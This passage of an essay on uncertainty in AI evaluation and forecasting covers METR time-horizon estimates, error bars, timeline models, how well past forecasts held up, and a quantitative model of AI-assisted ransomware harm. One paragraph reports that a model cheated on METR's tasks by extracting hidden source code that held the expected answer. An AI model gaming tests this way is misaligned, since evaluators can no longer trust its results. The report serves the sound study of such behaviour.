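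Barry tried about a dozen other shapes, including simple moving averages and curves with thicker tails. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He also left out one family at a time and measured how well each method predicted results on the omitted family. The logistic curve with one slope for all systems did best, so giving each system its own slope seems to add more noise than information.

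About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Leaving these tasks out changed most 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from five machine learning research tasks that the model was unusually good at. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the horizon dropped simply because a handful of tasks can change the estimate so much.

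Barry was least sure about how long the tasks take humans. About 80% of individual times are within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose times are overestimated, which probably inflates the time horizons of the strongest systems. Capping every task at eight hours lowers those horizons by 10 to 15%.

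To adjust for the noise more fully, Barry used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds extra random error to the human times, measures how the horizon changes as the error grows, and projects that relationship back to zero error. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but the projection is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase. He could not rule out a correct reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

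Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside METR's interval, and that the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. Each change on its own does leave the estimate inside the interval, but nearly all of them lower the 50% horizon, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. Leaving out the public tasks and adjusting for noise lowers the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the lower end of the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With the same changes, two of Barry's other curves give 5 hours 13 minutes and 5 hours 9 minutes, slightly below the interval. The interval may be wide enough but centered too high.

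The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the calculation. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR also has to decide which successes count. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Wrong causes of death on death certificates create a similar problem for radiation estimates, but those errors don't come from attempts to pass a test.

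### Adding tasks that do not exist

The horizon was even less certain for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, when it had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Such tests matter for safety because humans cannot read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The researchers used 31 sets of short-answer problems, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. The logistic curve gave a horizon of 150 minutes, with an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no useful upper end.

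They then added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every problem. The estimate dropped from 150 minutes to 19, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The next table gives the median of the resampled horizons for different numbers of imaginary sets. These medians differ somewhat from the best fit.

| Imaginary problem sets | Median horizon | 95% interval |
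|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 minutes to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 minutes to 37 minutes |

The imaginary failures work like the prior from the Czech and French miners. The more of them the researchers add, the narrower the interval gets and the closer the estimate moves to their assumption. The assumption has some support, since Astra also did badly on some short problems, such as sudoku, and would presumably fail much longer versions. But a critic pointed out that the real data were also compatible with success on about half of tasks lasting two to four hours. The interval of 8 minutes to an hour excludes that possibility only because of the researchers' assumption.

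They published the sensitivity analysis and said that they needed longer tasks. Their lower limit is more informative than their upper one. It is about 13 minutes with no imaginary problems, and adding 20 sets of them reduces it only to 7 minutes.

### The November 2026 update

The longer tasks in the update by Kinniment and colleagues partly solve this problem for METR's own measurements. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would make the horizon about ten times longer each year.

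Human completion times are hardest to get for the longest tasks. Cotra noted in March that the lengths of these tasks were more often guessed. She also questioned whether one person's working time is still a sensible measure for tasks that take weeks. A month-long software project can usually be divided among several people, so an AI system that can complete 80-hour pieces might complete much longer projects without being able to do anything harder.

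Open-ended tasks are also difficult because a computer cannot score them automatically. Besides asking models to design evaluations, METR had them score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. So models with a long horizon on tasks with checkable answers still do poorly on some tasks that need judgment, and an interval around the horizon does not measure this gap.

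### Is a longer task a harder task?

METR fits its curve by assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it, so going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks should be as large an improvement as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 by reanalyzing METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the January suite.

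They still assumed that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer, but used a flexible curve called a spline to let it rise at different rates over different lengths. In their more elaborate model, each task also has its own difficulty, which can be above or below what its length predicts. Tasks in the same family tend to deviate in the same direction, and repeated attempts are correlated.

The fitted difficulty barely changes between task lengths of two and 30 minutes, so a system that gets slightly better in that range can go from a horizon of four minutes to 15. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to METR's straight line.

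Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by fitting them to some task families and scoring their predictions on the others. On all 12 measures, both of their models did better on average than a logistic curve with a common slope. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the time of GPT-4. For some of these systems, the new estimate of the horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. METR's intervals, like those for the miners, assume that the equation has the right form.

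The methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After putting these estimates on the same scale as METR's published horizons, they found that the two followed each other almost exactly. METR's numbers therefore seem to measure ability well, even where they are poor estimates of the human time at which a system succeeds half the time.

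This is reassuring about the ranking of past models, but not about longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that another flat stretch could exist beyond 30 hours, in which case a small improvement would produce an enormous jump in the horizon. Researchers don't know the shape of the curve there, just as they didn't know the effect of radiation below the doses that most bomb survivors received. With AI, they can at least collect the missing data by building longer tasks.

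### Errors in the human times

Moss (2026) warned in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the intervals in that analysis were too narrow because it treated human times as known. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) addressed this problem in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the time horizons. This check allowed for tasks with few human attempts, tasks that no human completed, and failed attempts.

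Including the uncertainty from human times made the horizons' intervals only 14% wider. If the errors are independent, and so add in quadrature, this uncertainty is a little over half as large as the uncertainty METR already counts. The errors for individual tasks are often large, but overestimates for some tasks offset underestimates for others.

A shared error does not average out. If the people METR hired were all slower than typical professionals, every human time would be too long. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The contrast between independent and shared errors is similar for baseline lung cancer rates, where separate draws for each age gave a much narrower interval than a single draw for all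 ages.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. To see why, suppose a system's horizon was one hour a year ago and a new system's is eight hours, an increase of three doublings. If every human time is too long by a factor of 2.3, the true horizons are 26 minutes and about 3.5 hours. That is still three doublings in a year. In symbols, if the horizon at time T is h₀ × 2^(T/d), multiplying every measurement by k gives

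k × h₀ × 2^(T/d)

and the doubling time d is the same. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up or down without changing its slope. The date at which the line reaches a given threshold does move, by about 1.2 doubling times for a factor of 2.3.

An error in the human times that grows with the length of the task affects the slope. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, and they worked twice as fast as the people who did the one-hour tasks. A task recorded as taking 16 hours would have taken the others 32 hours. If the time horizon rose from one hour to 16 in 16 months, that would look like four doublings, or one every four months, but with consistent human times it would be five doublings, or one every 3.2 months.

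ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data. Kwa notes that METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so a twofold error between the shortest and longest tasks would change the doubling time by only about 7%. The bias matters more for the recent trend, which covers far fewer doublings. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has warned that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

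### Error bars for ordinary evaluations

Most AI evaluations report the share of questions a system gets right. If a system answers 400 independent questions and gets 70% right, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) = 2.3 percentage points

and the 95% interval is 70% plus or minus 4.5 points. But the questions are often related. For example, an evaluation may ask four questions about each of 100 passages, and a system that misunderstands a passage may get all four wrong.

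A clustered standard error accounts for the correlation between answers about the same passage. The evaluator subtracts the average score from each answer's score, adds up the differences within each passage, and squares those totals. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares, divided by the number of questions. When the differences within a passage tend to have the same sign, the totals are larger and so is the standard error. If the correlation between answers about the same passage is 0.5, the standard error rises by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 1.6. The interval becomes 70% plus or minus 7.1 points, as if there had been only 160 independent questions. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended clustered standard errors for AI evaluations in 2024, and METR's resampling of whole families serves the same purpose.

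When two systems answer the same questions, the evaluator can calculate the difference on each question and put an interval around the average difference. Suppose each system's score has a standard error of 2.3 points. The difference would have a standard error of 3.2 points if their answers were uncorrelated, but 2.3 points if the correlation were 0.5. The evaluator needs no additional data for this calculation.

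All these formulas rely on a normal approximation, which fails in small samples. If a system fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, its estimated success rate and standard error are both zero, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would rule out any chance of success. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives an upper limit of about 17%. The normal formula can also produce impossible values, like the negative LEAR from the BEIR VI model. With 19 successes in 20 attempts, it gives an interval from 85% to 105%.

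If the true success rate is 5%, a system will fail all 20 attempts 36% of the time, and the interval will then shrink to zero width and miss the true rate. It therefore contains the true rate only about 64% of the time, instead of 95%. A simple bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling 20 failures always gives 20 failures. Exact binomial intervals and Bayesian credible intervals avoid it and are easy to compute. The choice of interval matters most for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators often have few tasks and a success rate of a few percent could be alarming.

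Hierarchical Bayesian models also use results from other tasks. The evaluator assumes that the success rates in different task families come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution along with the rates. Suppose the rates in other families average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a system then succeeds on all five tasks in a new family, a typical hierarchical model would estimate its rate there at about 74% instead of 100%. With 50 successes out of 50, the estimate would be about 94%, because the new family's data would outweigh the results from other families.

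Sommer and colleagues also used evidence from other groups when they based a prior on the Czech and French miners, but they had to choose the prior's strength. A hierarchical model with data from dozens of task families can estimate how much the families differ, and so how much each family's estimate should depend on data from the others. If there were only three or four families, the evaluator's assumptions would again determine most of the answer.

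Barry lists a fully Bayesian version of the time horizon as a possible improvement. Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate model is already hierarchical, with variation between families, tasks and attempts, but they fitted it by maximum likelihood.

In safety evaluations, borrowing across tasks can understate a dangerous ability. If a system is unusually good at one dangerous kind of task, a hierarchical model will pull the estimate for that kind down toward the system's performance on other tasks, most strongly when there are few tests of the dangerous ability. An evaluator could reduce the problem by pooling only tasks that require similar skills, or by also reporting the result for the dangerous tasks separately.

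## How uncertain are forecasts of when a capability will arrive?

To estimate when AI systems will reach a capability, forecasters usually fit a trend to past measurements and extend it. The forecast date can be wrong because they misjudged how steep the trend is, or because the trend changes. Standard statistical methods give an interval for the steepness, but past data often contain little information about whether the trend will last.

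In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. The table shows how fast the horizon would grow at each end of that interval.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 months | 9 times | 850 times | 37 months |
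| 5.1 months | 5 times | 130 times | 51 months |

After a year, the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of less than 2, and after three years by more than 6. The dates when the two trends reach a given level are much closer together, because either trend gets there within a few years. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure how capable AI systems will be in 2029 and still give a fairly narrow interval for when they will cross a threshold. All these figures depend on the doubling time staying constant.

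### Four curves through the same data

Moss's model, like Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate one, lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An AI system's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty.

Moss then tried four curves for how ability grows over time. A straight line gives a constant doubling time, a quadratic or a power law gives a shrinking one, and a saturating curve eventually levels off. All four fit the existing data about equally well. The table lists the dates at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. A 125-year horizon is a possible requirement for fully automated coding.

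| Growth curve | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
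| Saturating | Almost never | | Almost never | |

The straight line's interval widens from 14 months at the nearer threshold to 28 months at the further one. The thresholds are about 10.5 doublings apart, which take 39 months at the fast end of Moss's interval and 54 months at the slow end, so the interval widens because the slope is uncertain.

It doesn't explain the differences between the curves. For the 125-year horizon, the straight line and the quadratic each give a mean date outside the other's 95% interval. An interval wide enough to cover all three rising curves would run from July 2028 to October 2033, and it would still leave out the saturating curve. If a forecaster gave the saturating curve more than a 2.5% chance of being right, a 95% interval would have no upper end. Similarly, a small probability that doses below some threshold are harmless would have brought the lower end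 of the EPA's radiation interval to zero.

Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date. The data did not move the estimate of that date from the prior. Moss concludes that the choice between curves depends mainly on one's priors.

In the comments, Thomas Kwa of METR noted that the measurements go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period. Moss added the older models and found that the four curves still fit about equally well, although the older results put a kink in the trend that no smooth curve fits well.

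Moss and Kwa disagreed more about the 80% horizon. Moss had argued that METR's figures were about ten times too long, because METR measured success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The success rate on a randomly chosen task is lower, since unusually hard tasks pull the average down more than unusually easy ones raise it. Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but doubted that METR's figure matched the definition based on a randomly chosen task either.

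A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model using the same definition as Moss, but its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's were about a tenth of METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were experts' guesses. Moss had treated these guesses as measurements, so errors in them would look like extra variation in difficulty.

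If the doubling time is constant, a twentyfold disagreement about the present horizon shifts every crossing date by about a year and a half. Moss writes that the choice of definition changes the dates by no more than about a year. That is roughly true for the accelerating curves, but the dates from the straight line shift by 20 months.

### Has progress sped up?

METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizon had been doubling every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, METR also noted then that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months, but only six data points supported this. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR's update, the estimate of the recent doubling time was about 3.5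 months.

Over 20 months, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 7, and a 3.5-month doubling time multiplies it by 52. A forecast made in March 2025 using the headline figure of seven months would have badly underestimated the systems of late 2026, while the tentative alternative of 3.5 months was about right. A narrow interval around seven months would not have helped, because it would have described the average pace since 2019. The narrow interval for the average Wismut miner was similarly unsuitable for a modern worker.

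Forecasters had reasons to expect the fast pace to end. *METR Time Horizons* argued that it came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could not keep expanding this training so fast once it used a large share of their computing power. The post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, METR's measurements showed little sign of a slowdown, and reported doubling times were still around four months or less.

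Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth curves on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the results up to some date, scored the curve's predictions of later results, then moved the date forward and repeated. Its main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. This method is closer to real forecasting than Moss's comparison, which measures how well a curve predicts results left out from anywhere in the data.

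Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch's general index of capabilities. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely.

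The fourth measure, based on a set of machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, conditions that AI companies have not trained them for. Only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in areas where a computer cannot easily check the answers. These areas may include dangerous capabilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, where checking an answer may require a laboratory.

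Epoch's best curve has a break in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Nobody could have estimated its size or date by fitting a trend to earlier models. A forecast to 2032 has to allow for more breaks, in either direction, and one past example is very little evidence for estimating them.

### From a trend to a distribution of dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built the most detailed public model of when AI capabilities will arrive. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI systems going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the models behind that scenario and put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

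The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that an AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In the original version, a forecaster chose the time horizon such a system would need and estimated how the horizon rises with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The model then projected effective compute, including how much AI systems would contribute to the research. The forecasters give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, and Monte Carlo simulation turns these into a distribution of dates.

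METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model and uses only eight itself. One of the 33 determines whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, and changing it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter represents the choice between Moss's straight line and the accelerating curves. Including it in the simulation is better than picking one curve, but the data hardly constrain it, so its distribution comes mostly from judgement.

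In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to set the date, partly because it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. One uses AI companies' revenue. The one they prefer uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In the simple version,

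months until Automated Coder = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where u is the present uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the doubling time of u − 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the answer changes with other values that the three forecasters discuss, keeping U at 20.

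| Present uplift | Doubling time | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic employees' average estimate) | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The low value comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was biased downward because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. The five-month doubling time is also a compromise. Estimates in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened that to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of deference to researchers who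 thought progress was slower.

Kokotajlo found that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave almost the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. But one person guessed the parameters for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views, although they mostly tried to choose them before looking at the results.

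The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. With Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80% to allow for mistakes and obstacles outside the model. This adjustment explicitly allows for model uncertainty, which the radon intervals do not, though its size is only a judgement.

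### How the dates moved in 2026

The group revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In the table, "expert-level AI" means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and "superhuman AI researcher" means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
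| January | Automated Coder in late 2029, expert-level AI in December 2030 | Automated Coder in early 2032, expert-level AI in January 2035 |
| April | Automated Coder in mid-2028, expert-level AI about 1.5 years earlier than before | Automated Coder in mid-2030, expert-level AI about 1.5 years earlier than before |
| August | Slightly earlier than in April; superhuman AI researcher as likely as not before 2029 | Slightly earlier than in April |
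| November | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

The dates for January and April are medians. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to newly measured models and METR's revised tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

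The November change came from METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. It put the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster. In January, Lifland's median forecast for expert-level AI had been 2035.

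Each new median in April almost certainly fell inside the earlier interval, because a shift of a year or two is small for forecasts this spread out. Halstead, for example, still gave a 20% chance that the Automated Coder would come after January 2035. In November, a date in 2027 would have been inside Kokotajlo's 80% interval from August if Kokotajlo had given at least a 10% chance to earlier dates. That seems likely, because one of the methods in the August update already pointed to an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

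The speedup was more surprising. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's model distributions, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4%, so the new estimate fell outside its central 90% interval. The speedup is a better test of the group's intervals than a median, which is only another forecast by the same people. But METR's estimate of the speedup is uncertain too, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3.

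Lifland and colleagues got new dates by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May made the median later. Very few of the original simulations match the November figure, so the result depends heavily on the tails of distributions that the forecasters chose before they saw this evidence. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

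Not everyone accepted the new forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and noted that small changes in how fast progress accelerates change the date dramatically. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings but argued that they cover only the automation of AI research, not how long it would then take to reach expert-level AI in every field. That step may require data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect.

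The forecasters have moved their dates later as well as earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was 2070 in 2018, 2027 at the end of 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026. The change of direction is mildly reassuring, because people who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, and a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that they were reacting too slowly. But swings of several years within a year mean that any one of these medians deserves little weight without its interval.

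### How often have the intervals been right?

No published study seems to measure the coverage of AI forecasts, meaning how often outcomes fall within the stated intervals. Most scoring compares central estimates with outcomes. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is an exception on a very small scale. It covers 18 months of predictions by several groups and includes Todd's own intervals.

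Todd made formal forecasts for a panel called LEAP in August 2025. The 80% time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and the share of work done with AI were inside Todd's intervals or on course to be. The other two outcomes were far outside them. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Todd expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI systems had reached 53% a year earlier.

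Other groups mostly did worse. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

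In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Planned Obsolescence revisited the forecast in February, and Cotra now thought it was too low. After METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours. If the upper half of the January forecast was log-normal, it implied only about a 1% chance of such a result.

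But Cotra's January forecast may turn out to be more accurate than the revision. GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish week-long tasks by November. If that means a horizon of roughly 40 hours, it is at the top of the January range and well short of 100 hours. Outcomes should also fall outside a 20th-to-80th percentile range two times in five, so a result just outside it would not be a serious failure.

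Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, possibly reaching an eight-hour horizon by that August, but progress was much slower.

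Two misses in five is weak evidence that Todd's intervals were too narrow. If they were 80% intervals and the outcomes were independent, there would be at least two misses 26% of the time. But the outcomes were not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or revert to the old pace. It continued and raised scores on both benchmarks, so the two misses are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

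Correlated misses make a forecasting record much less informative. If the correlation between any two misses is ρ, then n forecasts carry about as much information as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 forecasts carry about as much information as two independent ones. A few people forecasting several benchmarks over the same 18 months therefore cannot provide a good test of coverage, however many questions they answer.

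Scoring the forecasts in October also makes it easier to find ones that were too slow than ones that were too fast, because a benchmark's record score can only go up. A December forecast that was too low can be proved wrong in September, but one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the end of December. The timing can't explain a miss as large as 94% against 32%, but it could affect the overall count.

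The main reason to think that some of the intervals were too narrow is that the forecasters already knew about the uncertainty that led to their errors. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. When two trends are plausible, neither may predict the halfway point, and the interval has to include both. Cotra's forecast shows how wide such an interval can be. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives 18 hours at the end of 2026, and a 3.5-month doubling time gives 66. Someone who thought the two equally likely would have put the 80th percentile above 66 hours, rather than at 40.

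The AI Futures Project's forecasts may be especially hard to score. Since August the forecasters have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible. In November they called for an industry-wide pause. If companies or governments slow development substantially, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast dates would have been right.

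## Can the rate of AI-enabled harm be estimated as a baseline times an uplift?

Even a perfect forecast of what AI systems will be able to do would not tell us how often people will use them to cause harm. Murray and colleagues estimate the harm by multiplying four factors:

harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

The total uplift is the ratio of this product with AI to the product without it, so

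extra harm = baseline harm × (uplift − 1)

The ERR in the LEAR formula corresponds to the uplift minus 1. But radon acts only on the rate of lung cancer, whereas AI can raise all four factors at once, and the increases multiply. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the harm would be 1.5⁴, or about five, times the baseline.

### A baseline for ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom.

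There is no registry of such gangs, so the researchers estimated their number by narrowing down a larger group. They assumed that about 700 "affiliates" carry out attacks using ransomware supplied by someone else. They then assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 80 of those 200 target companies of the right size, that 32 of those 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that 10 of those 32 break in by the chosen route. Lower and higher fractions gave estimates of 1 and 40 gangs, which they used as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

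For the number of attempts, they made three estimates. The gang's working time would allow about 150 a year, records of past attacks suggested 350, and the income needed to keep the gang together suggested 400. They chose 200. They then estimated the chance of success at each step of an attack, which gave 6.4% overall, and put the damage at about $0.8 million per success, mostly the victim's recovery costs. The baseline is therefore

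10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Most records of past attacks show three to six successful attacks per affiliate per year, but it is unclear whether an affiliate is one person or a whole gang. The researchers treated an affiliate as one person in this calculation and multiplied by ten to get a gang's total, although they had counted whole gangs as affiliates when estimating the number of actors. A gang has about 35 successes a year if an affiliate is one person, and about 4 if it is a whole gang. The model's figure of 13 is between the two, so this ambiguity alone could put the baseline off by a factor of 3 in either direction.

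The researchers also checked the product against outside data. Their figures imply ransom payments of about $20 million a year to the ten gangs. Scaled up to everyone they think is in the business, this is about $600 million, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for all ransoms in 2024. The check is useful because it tests several factors together, and an overestimate of one can offset an underestimate of another. But it depends on a guess that about 3,000 people work as affiliates and earn similar amounts, and it doesn't test the recovery costs.

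Ransomware data are much poorer than national death records because victims often keep quiet and gangs rarely report their failures. To test the baselines further, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that a specialist can catch large errors, but they tested only one reviewer and don't claim that smaller errors would have stood out.

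### From test scores to uplift

There is even less data on the uplift, because nobody has records that compare criminals with and without AI. The researchers instead asked experts to infer it from two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find.

They ranked each set by difficulty and picked five tasks from it. For each task, an expert imagined an AI system that could do that task and all the easier ones but usually failed at harder ones, then estimated one factor of the model for criminals with full access to that system. Each expert made 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, giving for each a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

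The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts made their estimates alone, discussed them in a workshop, and then revised them. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value only a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every task, as though AI's abilities made no difference to the factor being estimated. The experts disagreed more about the numbers of gangs and attacks as the tasks got harder.

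Some of the tasks are weakly related to the factors they are used to estimate. Neither test includes negotiation, so the experts had to use an AI system's ability to solve Cybench puzzles to estimate how often victims would pay a ransom. The researchers chose Cybench because they thought its cryptography tasks might indicate how well the criminals would encrypt the files.

The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different specialists in the other eight scenarios because human experts were too slow and expensive. In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when multiplied together, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

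### A 200-fold interval

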